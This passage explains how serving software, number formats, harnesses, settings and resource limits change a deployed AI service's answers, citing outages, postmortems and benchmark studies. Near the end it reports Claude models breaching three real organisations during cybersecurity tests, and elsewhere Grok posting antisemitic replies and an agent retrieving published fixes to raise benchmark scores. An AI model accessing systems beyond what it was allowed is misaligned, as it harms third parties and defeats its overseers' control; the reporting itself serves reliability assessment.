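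Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of such a failure. Its network sits between websites and their visitors, and one of its services uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to have come from a bot rather than a person. The model depends on a feature file, which lists the traits it uses. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so the model can keep up with new kinds of bots.

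At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the access permissions on a database. The query that built the feature file listed columns but did not specify a database. Before the change, it returned each column once. Afterwards it also returned columns from a second set of tables, and the file more than doubled in length. The software that read the file had reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use, but the new file exceeded that limit.

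Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. The new version crashed and returned error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers' bot-blocking rules turned away many legitimate visitors. Customers on the old version who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. An oracle that counted only error pages would have missed the old version's failures.

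At first the network repeatedly failed and recovered because the permission change was reaching the database in stages, and each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. This pattern made the staff suspect an attack. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 an earlier, correct file had restored most traffic. The remaining services returned to normal at 17:06.

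Visitors were making the same kinds of requests as before, and the trained model was the same, but a request that succeeded at 11:00 could fail at noon because the surrounding data had changed. Tests with the usual 60-feature file, however many were run, would have given no evidence of how the software would handle a file with more than 200 features. The reasoning behind the limit resembles that of the Ariane engineers about horizontal velocity, since both margins were ample for the values seen until then.

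An annual average would also describe the outage poorly. The main disruption lasted about three hours, or 0.035 per cent of a year. Even if every request had failed during that time, a service with steady traffic and no other failures would have succeeded on more than 99.96 per cent of requests that year. But the failures came together, so a shop could have lost three hours of trade. For shared data, an assessor should therefore estimate how often a bad update occurs and how long it lasts, as well as the share of requests that fail.

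Of the three ways to treat a condition, only bounding it works well here. Cloudflare can't keep the file fixed, because an old file misses new bots, and a sample of past files would not have included an oversized one. It can bound the file by checking each new version before using it and keeping the last good one if the check fails. Cloudflare has since said that it will check the configuration files it generates as strictly as files from users, and add more switches for turning features off across the network.

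The operator of a document collection can apply similar checks. If an assistant passes the five best-matching passages to its model, and a faulty import stores one document five times, the model may receive five copies of the same passage. Counting duplicates would catch this error, though a size limit would not. The operator can also compare the number of documents with the previous day's and test a few questions with known answers before the new collection goes live. A document can pass all these checks and still contain a false statement, so the assessor also needs to sample the contents.

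## Libraries and the software beneath the model

Cloudflare's oversized file caused different failures in the two versions of its traffic software because the code around the trained model differed. A language model also depends on surrounding code. Its weights are a file of numbers, and other programs must load the file, carry out the arithmetic and turn the results into text.

| Layer | Work it does | Examples |
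|---|---|---|
| Framework | Expresses the model as a sequence of mathematical operations | PyTorch, TensorFlow |
| Numerical kernels | Carry out single operations, such as multiplying two matrices | NVIDIA's cuBLAS library |
| Compiler | Translates operations into processor instructions, often rearranging them to save time | XLA |
| Driver | Lets the operating system control the processor | NVIDIA's GPU driver |
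| Inference server | Receives requests, groups them and returns the text | vLLM, SGLang |
| Processor | Does the arithmetic | NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips |

Most of the software in this table consists of dependencies, which are programs the system needs but somebody else maintains. Their maintainers update them on their own schedules, and an update to any of them can change a model's answers while the weights stay the same.

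### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Many AI services use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, or BF16, in which the first number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. The two results differ by almost 0.8 per cent. The 32-bit format FP32 has 23 bits for the fraction, compared with 7 in BF16, and gives the same result in both orders for these numbers, although other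 sums can still differ slightly.

A language model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, so these differences reach the probabilities it assigns to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of token is, and at zero the service always takes the most probable one. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. Another run of the same question gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, so the output changed to "have".

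The model reads each chosen token before it picks the next, so once rounding flips a choice, the two runs continue from different texts and can become very different. In most places the leading token is so far ahead that rounding doesn't change the choice. Longer answers contain more near-ties, so reasoning models are the most exposed because they write out long chains of working before they answer.

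### How other users' traffic changes an answer

A GPU has many cores working in parallel. Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to the GPU adding numbers in whatever order the cores happen to finish, which would make results vary at random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, quotes their explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. It adds that the calculation a language model does for each token normally has no step whose order depends on which core finishes first.

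The company instead blames the batch size, which rises and falls with the load on the server. Each core can compute a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial sums at the end. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The number of other users' requests can thus affect an answer, though their content does not. A customer who sends the same request twice at temperature zero can get different answers because the server was busier the second time.

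Yuan and colleagues reported measurements that are consistent with this account as well as their own. They varied the batch size and the type and number of processors, and each of these can change the order of addition without any randomness inside the chip.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

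Batch-invariant kernels fix this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, an ordinary kernel may split a sum over 1,000 stored positions into four pieces of 250 when the server is quiet and leave it whole when the server is busy. The batch-invariant kernel always uses pieces of 256, with a last piece of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

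Batch-invariant kernels slow the server down. On a smaller model with one GPU, the standard vLLM server took 26 seconds to complete 1,000 requests of about 100 output tokens each. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, about 60 per cent longer than the standard server. The company had not put much work into optimising the kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, another inference server, have since built on them.

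The Feynman experiment measured variation between answers rather than errors. Queens is part of New York City, so the first disagreement was between two acceptable wordings. But this variation prevents testers from checking a library update by comparing outputs from before and after it. No completion appeared more than 78 times in 1,000, so two runs of the unchanged service would match less than 8 per cent of the time. A tester would see differences in almost every comparison even if the update had no effect. Batch-invariant kernels make the comparison useful again by removing this variation.

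### Twelve ways to run the same weights

Yuan and colleagues measured whether such differences change the number of correct answers. They ran four open-weight models, two of them reasoning models, at temperature zero in 12 configurations that varied the type of NVIDIA GPU (A100 or L40S), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests). They repeated the runs in BF16, FP32 and FP16, a 16-bit format with 10 fraction bits. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for two of the five test sets, AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems).

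| Model | BF16, AIME'24 | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME'24 | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME'24 | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

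The largest figure, described in the paper's abstract as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations must be wider. But each AIME'24 problem is worth 3.33 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On the larger test, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point.

The number format mattered far more than the hardware. For the first model on MATH500, the researchers measured how much the leading token's probability varied between configurations before the answers diverged. On A100s, the average standard deviation was 0.39 percentage points in BF16 and 0.055 in FP16, a sevenfold difference. On L40S chips, the BF16 figure was 0.36. Batches of 8 gave 0.38 and batches of 32 gave 0.34. The number of GPUs had no consistent effect across the two chip types.

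Accuracy itself did not clearly follow any of these factors. On AIME'24, the standard deviation of the first model's accuracy in BF16 was 13.5 points on four L40S chips and 3.3 on two. In FP16, it was 5.1 points on four chips and 10.7 on two. Each figure comes from only three batch sizes, so the reversal is probably chance. Yuan and colleagues point out that a changed probability often does not change which token is chosen, and that replacing "the" with "that" may leave the final answer correct.

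On AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation of answer length for a single problem was typically over 9,000 tokens for both reasoning models and about 210 or less for the other two. If the operator limits time or length, whether an answer finishes can therefore depend on the batch size.

FP32 removes nearly all of this variation, but it doubles memory use and running time. The researchers propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It was almost as stable as full FP32 and used 34 per cent less memory. All four models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers warn that much larger ones might behave differently.

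### Comparison with sampling error

It is mostly reasonable for an assessor who wants only an average failure rate to ignore small numerical differences, although Thinking Machines Lab calls it defeatist for engineers to ignore them on the grounds that their systems are already "probabilistic". If a model solves half of all problems of a certain kind, its score on a test of 30 has a standard error of 9.1 points from the choice of problems alone, which is as large as the worst figure in the table. With 500 problems and an accuracy of 90 per cent, the standard error is 1.3 points, while the BF16 figures for MATH500 range from 0.8 to 1.6.

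An assessor who runs each demand once, under whatever load the server has at the time, doesn't need to add a separate error for rounding to the standard error. Each result is a success or a failure, and the usual formula for the standard error already includes every source of chance that affects it, including rounding. If rounding affects each question independently, scores from rerunning a fixed set of questions cannot vary more than scores from fresh sets would. The first model's figure of 9.15 points is about equal to that maximum, which would mean the model had a roughly even chance of solving almost every problem. But with only 12 configurations, the estimate could easily be off by a fifth, so the true figure may be closer to 7.

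Averaging reduces the variation, as it should if the cause is chance. Yuan and colleagues also ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged the scores over repeated runs. For the first model in BF16, the standard deviation of the average AIME'24 scores across six configurations fell from 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem to 0.4 points with 64. For the second model it fell from 1.5 to 0.9, close to the halving expected when the number of runs quadruples.

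Numerical noise does more harm when someone compares two models after a single run of each. If each score has a standard deviation of 9 points and the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 13 points. A ten-point lead on AIME'24 could then come from the batch size.

The average also doesn't show whether a person who repeats a request will get the same result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat floating-point differences as one symptom of a wider lack of consistency. To measure outcome consistency, they run each task several times, find its success rate p, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose one assistant always solves 90 per cent of tasks and never solves the rest, while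 another solves each task 90 per cent of the time. Both fail on 10 per cent of demands, but the first scores 1 and the second 0.64.

Users can learn not to give the first assistant the tenth task. When the second assistant fails, they can try again, provided they notice the failure. An assistant that always fails would also have a consistency score of 1, so the score is useful only alongside a failure rate.

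### Faulty conversions

More testing reduces the error from chance, but it does not reduce the loss from software changes that push answers mainly in one direction. Converting a model from one framework to another can cause such a loss. Developers convert models because a phone or chip may support only certain frameworks, and they usually use a program to rewrite the model in the new format.

*An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) converted models trained in TensorFlow for use in other frameworks. Most kept their accuracy, but ResNet-20, an image classifier, fell from 82.66 to 74.35 per cent when the researchers moved it to Microsoft's CNTK. On a test of 10,000 images, the standard error at this level of accuracy is about 0.4 points, so a drop of more than eight points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

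Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023), in *FetaFix*, examined 36 conversions of image classifiers. In 11 cases the converted model did not run, in 15 it ran but labelled some images differently from the original, and in 10 it showed no visible fault. FetaFix, the researchers' tool for locating and repairing such faults, repaired or greatly improved 14 of the 15 models whose labels differed. This suggests that most of the label differences came from correctable conversion errors rather than ordinary rounding, because editing the converted model would not remove rounding differences.

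A developer notices at once when a converted model does not run, as happened with the 11 failed conversions. Such failures therefore rarely reach users unless an automatic update installs an incompatible version in a working service. A model that runs but mislabels some images is more dangerous because it appears to work. Someone has to compare its labels with those of the original model to find the fault.

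Devices seem to matter less than frameworks for image classifiers. In tests of four well-known classifiers, changing the framework altered up to 57 per cent of the labels, while changing the hardware or compiler optimisation had no such effect. In *Exploring Robustness of Image Recognition Models on Hardware Accelerators*, Louloudakis, Gibson and Cano deliberately introduced faults into the code and ran it on several devices. Faults in the layers, number types or inputs crashed the models or severely reduced their performance, in much the same way on every device.

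This reassurance about hardware does not extend to language models. An image classifier makes one choice per picture, and the top label often scores well above the others, whereas a reasoning model may make ten thousand choices in a row, each affected by the ones before it.

### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

Two companies that serve the same open-weight model can choose different kernels, number formats and processors, and a single company can do the same when it serves its own model in several places. Anthropic offers its Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and its own service, and runs them on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the serving software (*A postmortem of three recent issues*,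 2025).

The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for a coming version that could take much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August sent more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share on Anthropic's own service reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18 per cent on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Vertex AI. These figures cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. If the wrong servers failed ten percentage points more often than the right ones, the fault would have added 1.6 points to the failure probability on Anthropic's service in that hour, and at most about 0.02 points on Bedrock.

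Even an average for one platform would mislead some customers, because routing was "sticky". If a user's first request went to the wrong server, the next would probably go there too. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

The second fault was a configuration error on the TPU servers, introduced on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English question could get an answer with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

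The third fault was a compiler bug that an earlier workaround had hidden. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they rewrote this part of the code, because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed the separate compiler bug, which affected a fast approximate search for the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the search returned completely wrong results.

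In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, changing the batch size moved scores in no clear direction. With this fault, it could trigger a real loss of quality, so an assessor can't assume that every batch effect averages out. Anthropic switched to an exact search and accepted a small loss of speed. Neither this fault nor the corrupted output affected Bedrock or Vertex AI.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups did not reveal the problem. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. This account comes from the company whose service failed, but it is detailed, and much of it is unflattering.

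The first fault would have been hard to detect at its original size. Suppose a service normally fails on 5 per cent of requests, and a fault affects 0.8 per cent of all requests and adds a failure in half of those. The failure rate rises by 0.4 percentage points. The operator would need about 25,000 tests before the change and as many after it for this rise to equal two standard errors. With batch-invariant kernels, the operator could instead compare outputs from before and after the change. If the fault changes every reply it touches, 373 independent requests have a 95 per cent chance of including an affected one.

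Both tests have to use the same routing as customers' requests, or they will miss the fault. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Such tests would not cover every cause of worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports a later episode in which the company blamed changes to the Claude Code product, while the API and the model weights were unaffected.

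### Pinned versions and containers

An operator pins a dependency by specifying its exact version, so that an installer cannot substitute a newer one. A container packages a program with its libraries, so the operator can run the same versions on many machines. Pinning and containers both prevent the breakage that occurs when one library updates and another no longer works with it. They also let the operator identify which libraries belong to the assessed version and return to an earlier set when an update goes wrong.

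Containers do not fix the batch size or the processor. All 1,000 Feynman completions could have come from the same container and still differed, because the variation arises from traffic. A container also normally relies on the driver of the machine that runs it, and an operator who rents computing power may get an A100 one day and an L40S the next. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a change of GPU or PyTorch version can alter results even when repeated runs on one machine agree exactly. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) confirms that batch-invariant kernels still depend on the type of GPU. It proposes a system, ReproFuse, that restricts all arithmetic to one standardised operation to get identical results on different types. Until an operator adopts such a system, the processor type and driver version belong in the description of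 the assessed version along with the libraries.

Exact repetition also doesn't guarantee correctness. Pinning a library that has a bug preserves the bug, and a reproducible conversion of ResNet-20 would lose the same eight points every time. A system can also send requests to the wrong servers even if every server runs exactly the software its operator intended.

Customers of a hosted model can pin the libraries in their own programs but not those on the provider's servers. They can ask for a dated model version, but if that fixes only the weights, the provider may still change the kernels, the compiler or the number format. Customers who need more control can run an open-weight model on their own machines, but they must then maintain every layer themselves. Those who stay with the hosted model can send the same set of requests every day and watch for a lasting change in the share that fail.

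Pinning a library's version delays security fixes as well as unwanted changes, though it also gives some protection against new releases that an attacker has compromised. A version pinned for years eventually becomes hard to run. Louloudakis and colleagues could not use an older tool for repairing model conversions because it targets framework versions that are now obsolete.

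## Settings as environment

Settings are values, such as the system prompt, that someone chooses at deployment without changing the weights. Editing one sentence of the system prompt can change a model's answers even if the operator has pinned every library. Settings that the operator fixes are part of the assessed version. Many services also let users choose some settings, which vary from one demand to the next like the rest of the operational profile.

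| Group | Examples | How a success can become a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | System prompt, tool descriptions | A rule that suits most requests spoils the answer to others |
| Generation | Temperature, reasoning effort, output length | The model picks an unlikely token, stops reasoning too soon or hits the length limit |
| Surrounding program | Tools, context management, retries | The program drops information the model needs, or repeats an action that had already succeeded |
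| Resources | Memory, time limits | The server stops the work before it finishes |
| Access | Permissions, network | The model cannot open a file it needs, or reaches a system it should not |

### Instructions

Each line of the system prompt can affect every answer. A 100-word limit in the letter assistant's prompt may improve most replies, but it may also remove the paragraph about the appeal deadline from a letter refusing a claim.

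On 8 July 2025, a few lines of instructions led Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to post antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had added obsolete instructions to the ones Grok was using, and it stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. These were instructions not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

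The harm from these instructions depended on the posts Grok was answering. Matching the tone of a gardening thread does little damage, but xAI found that the instructions led Grok to reinforce hate speech in threads that contained it. A test on ordinary threads could therefore have missed most of the failures. But Engadget reports that some of the offensive replies came without hate speech in the thread to prompt them.

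xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That is a fair description of what changed. It doesn't follow that the model had no part in the failure, since another model might have ignored the same lines or refused to follow them. A test of the new instructions has to use the model that will receive them.

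### Temperature, effort and length

At temperature T, the service raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the right token has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1 and a wrong one has 0.1, the model picks the wrong one 10 per cent of the time. At temperature 0.5 the error rate is 0.01/(0.81 + 0.01), or 1.2 per cent, and at zero the model always picks the right token.

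A low temperature does not always help. If the right token has a probability of 0.4 and the wrong one has 0.6, the model fails 60 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and every time at zero. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it, and they warn that their experiments may overestimate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to be most accurate.

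Reasoning effort controls how much working the model does before it answers. More effort usually improves answers to hard questions, but it takes longer and uses more tokens. If the working counts towards the output limit, a model on high effort can reach the limit before it writes the answer. The oracle then records a failure even if the working contained the right result.

### One model, two harnesses

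The program around a model, often called a harness or scaffold, sends the model input, runs the tools it requests, and determines how much of the earlier work remains available to it. On 3 September 2026, the organisation ARC Prize published scores for OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, under two harnesses. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

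ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The best score was 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long history instead of cutting it off. The two best scores come from different effort levels, so the fuller results are a better basis for comparing the harnesses.

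| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by 35.9 points and lowered the cost of the run from about $26,100 to $17,300. The scores reflect how few actions the model takes compared with human players, so 62.7 per cent is not the share of games it solved, and the remaining 37.3 per cent is not a failure probability.

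OpenAI had described the likely mechanism about five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, the score rose to 38.3 per cent with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI changed both settings for that comparison and gives no separate score for each, so each setting's share of the gain is unknown.

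Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that, in a widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9 per cent came from the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent came from the standard harness. TNW had earlier published the same comparison without mentioning the different harnesses.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because the standard harness compares models through the same plain interface, while the Provider Adapter measures a model with the features its provider built for it. OpenAI recommends testing with its own settings, arguing that they match ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The company benefits from the higher score, but its argument is sound for customers of those products. A customer whose own program discards the reasoning after each step needs a test of that program, because OpenAI's settings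 do not match it.

Retries by the harness can also help or harm. If a search times out, trying again often works. But if the letter assistant sends a letter and the mail server's confirmation gets lost, a harness that treats the missing confirmation as a failure will send the letter twice. Before retrying an action that changes something, the program has to check whether the first attempt succeeded.

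### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Changes to several settings can make a programming tool worse at once. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes, none of which altered the model weights.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking could make the program appear frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the new default. Anthropic made high effort the default again on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers.

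Changing a default alters how often each value of a setting is used, but does not fix the value, because users can override it. Suppose a tool fails on 5 per cent of tasks at high effort and 7 per cent at medium. If the share of tasks run at medium effort rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the overall failure probability rises from 5.2 to 6.8 per cent, even though the available options are the same.

The second change, on 26 March, was to context management. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once. A bug made it do so on every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Testing with new sessions, or even with long histories, could not have revealed the fault unless the session had been idle for an hour.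 Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

In the third change, on 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. In a broader set of tests run after the complaints, two models scored 3% lower on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

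The dates help explain why complaints were so inconsistent. The first two changes overlapped for 12 days. Between 10 and 16 April, users with the corrected program encountered none of the three changes, and then the third took effect. InfoQ notes that symptoms also varied with the features people used.

A fall of 3 points is hard to detect because agents' scores vary even when nothing has changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a set of programming problems, using three models and two scaffolds. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they selected, and its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of at least 2.1 points, so comparing one run with each prompt could easily miss the fall or show one by chance.

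### Memory and time

A program that answers a question in one step needs little from the server besides the model. An agent that writes software may install libraries, start other programs and run tests, and it can fail because the machine runs out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer. The company ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six resource limits.

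Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Under the strictest setting, the server guaranteed that amount but stopped the task as soon as it used more, so a brief peak could end a task that would otherwise have succeeded. The loosest setting had no upper limit. From the strictest setting to the loosest, the success rate rose by 6 percentage points, and the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 0.5 per cent.

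Those two improvements did not occur together at every limit. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut infrastructure errors from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent, but the success rate changed so little that the difference could be chance. Most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway, so an analyst who counted every crash as a lost success would have expected too large a gain.

When the memory limit was raised from three times the recommendation to no limit, infrastructure errors fell by a further 1.6 percentage points and successes rose by almost 4. Avoided crashes could account for at most 1.6 points of that rise. Anthropic attributes the rest to the agent using methods that were impossible with less memory. In one statistical task, some models start by installing many large Python libraries, which uses up a small memory allowance before they write any of the solution.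 Others write the mathematics themselves using the standard library. A strict limit favours the second approach, so it can change how two models compare as well as how often each succeeds.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents repair faults in existing software. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The standard error of that difference could be around one point, so this result alone is weak evidence, although it is in the same direction as the first experiment's.

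Anthropic recommends that test designers state both the guaranteed resources and the point at which the server stops a task, and it is skeptical of leads under 3 points unless the configurations match. Tests that support a reliability claim about a particular service should use the limits that will apply in use, because a developer who tests with unlimited memory and then rents small machines has tested a different version of the service.

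Testers sometimes leave out tasks that their equipment cannot run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues. If a model solved 70 per cent of the 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8 to 71.4 per cent, depending on how many of the other 23 it would solve.

Time limits make an agent's score depend on the speed of the service. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its servers responded more slowly when they were busy, but it has not measured the effect formally. With a five-minute limit, the same model given the same request may succeed at night but run out of time in the afternoon.

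### Access to files and the internet

An agent needs enough access to do its work, but too much can raise its test score by letting it find existing solutions. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks whose solutions may exist online or in the project's recorded history. It found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63 per cent of its successful repairs. After Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent.

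Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus's 87.1 points, yet the score fell by only 14 under the restrictions. Assuming they blocked every copy of the stored answers, the model could apparently solve many of those problems on its own. Whether a retrieved fix should count as a success depends on the intended use. A company may be glad when an agent finds a published fix, but it can't expect one for a fault nobody has seen before.

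On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a more serious mistake about access. Its testers had assumed that models in some cybersecurity evaluations had no connection to the open internet, but bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that a "configuration error" had provided one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that a review of 141,006 runs identified six affected ones.

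Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500, but this rate is a poor estimate of the risk in any other setting. It averages over whatever tests the company happened to run, and it counts a breach of a real organisation the same as a wrong answer in an exercise. The testers had treated the network as fixed at "off" when it was not. They could have limited the harm only by making sure the network was off before the tests began, for example by checking from inside each test environment that no outside address would respond, because a written record of the intended configuration is not enough.

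### Three robustness ratios

The comparisons so far each concern one or two settings. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure many agents' sensitivity to changed conditions in the same way. Each of their three measures is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under the original conditions, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60 to 54 per cent scores 0.90, and one whose accuracy improves scores 1.

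Fault robustness covers failures of the tools and services an agent calls. The researchers gave each call a 20 per cent chance of a simulated fault. Timeouts made up 30 per cent of these faults, server errors 25 per cent, rejections for too many requests 20 per cent and network errors 15 per cent. The rest were incomplete, malformed or empty responses.

Environment robustness here covers only changes in the format of data and tools that don't change the meaning, so it is narrower than "environment" in reliability engineering. In the airline tests, for example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. An agent that understands the contents should handle either form.

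Prompt robustness concerns the wording of the user's request, so it measures sensitivity to demands rather than to the operator's settings. GPT-4o wrote five alternative versions of each task, with the abbreviations, fragments and typing errors of real users. These versions were not always equivalent. One example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a rewritten version asks for the population of Paris, which removes two steps and makes the task easier as well as less formal.

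The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that may require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers used 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

Most models scored close to 1 for fault and environment robustness on τ-bench, and high on GAIA. Prompt robustness varied much more. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when the wording changed, but several models lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request allows only a few actions however the customer phrases it, while a reworded research question can send an agent on a different search from the start.

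Princeton HAL's *Robustness on GAIA*, the study's online results, gives figures for individual agents. Among the eight with the highest overall robustness, the ratios ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 for faults, from 0.93 to 1.00 for changed formats and from 0.70 to 0.94 for changed wording. One agent with a baseline accuracy of 71.5 per cent had a ratio of 0.89 for changed wording, so its failure rate rose from 28.5 to about 36 per cent.

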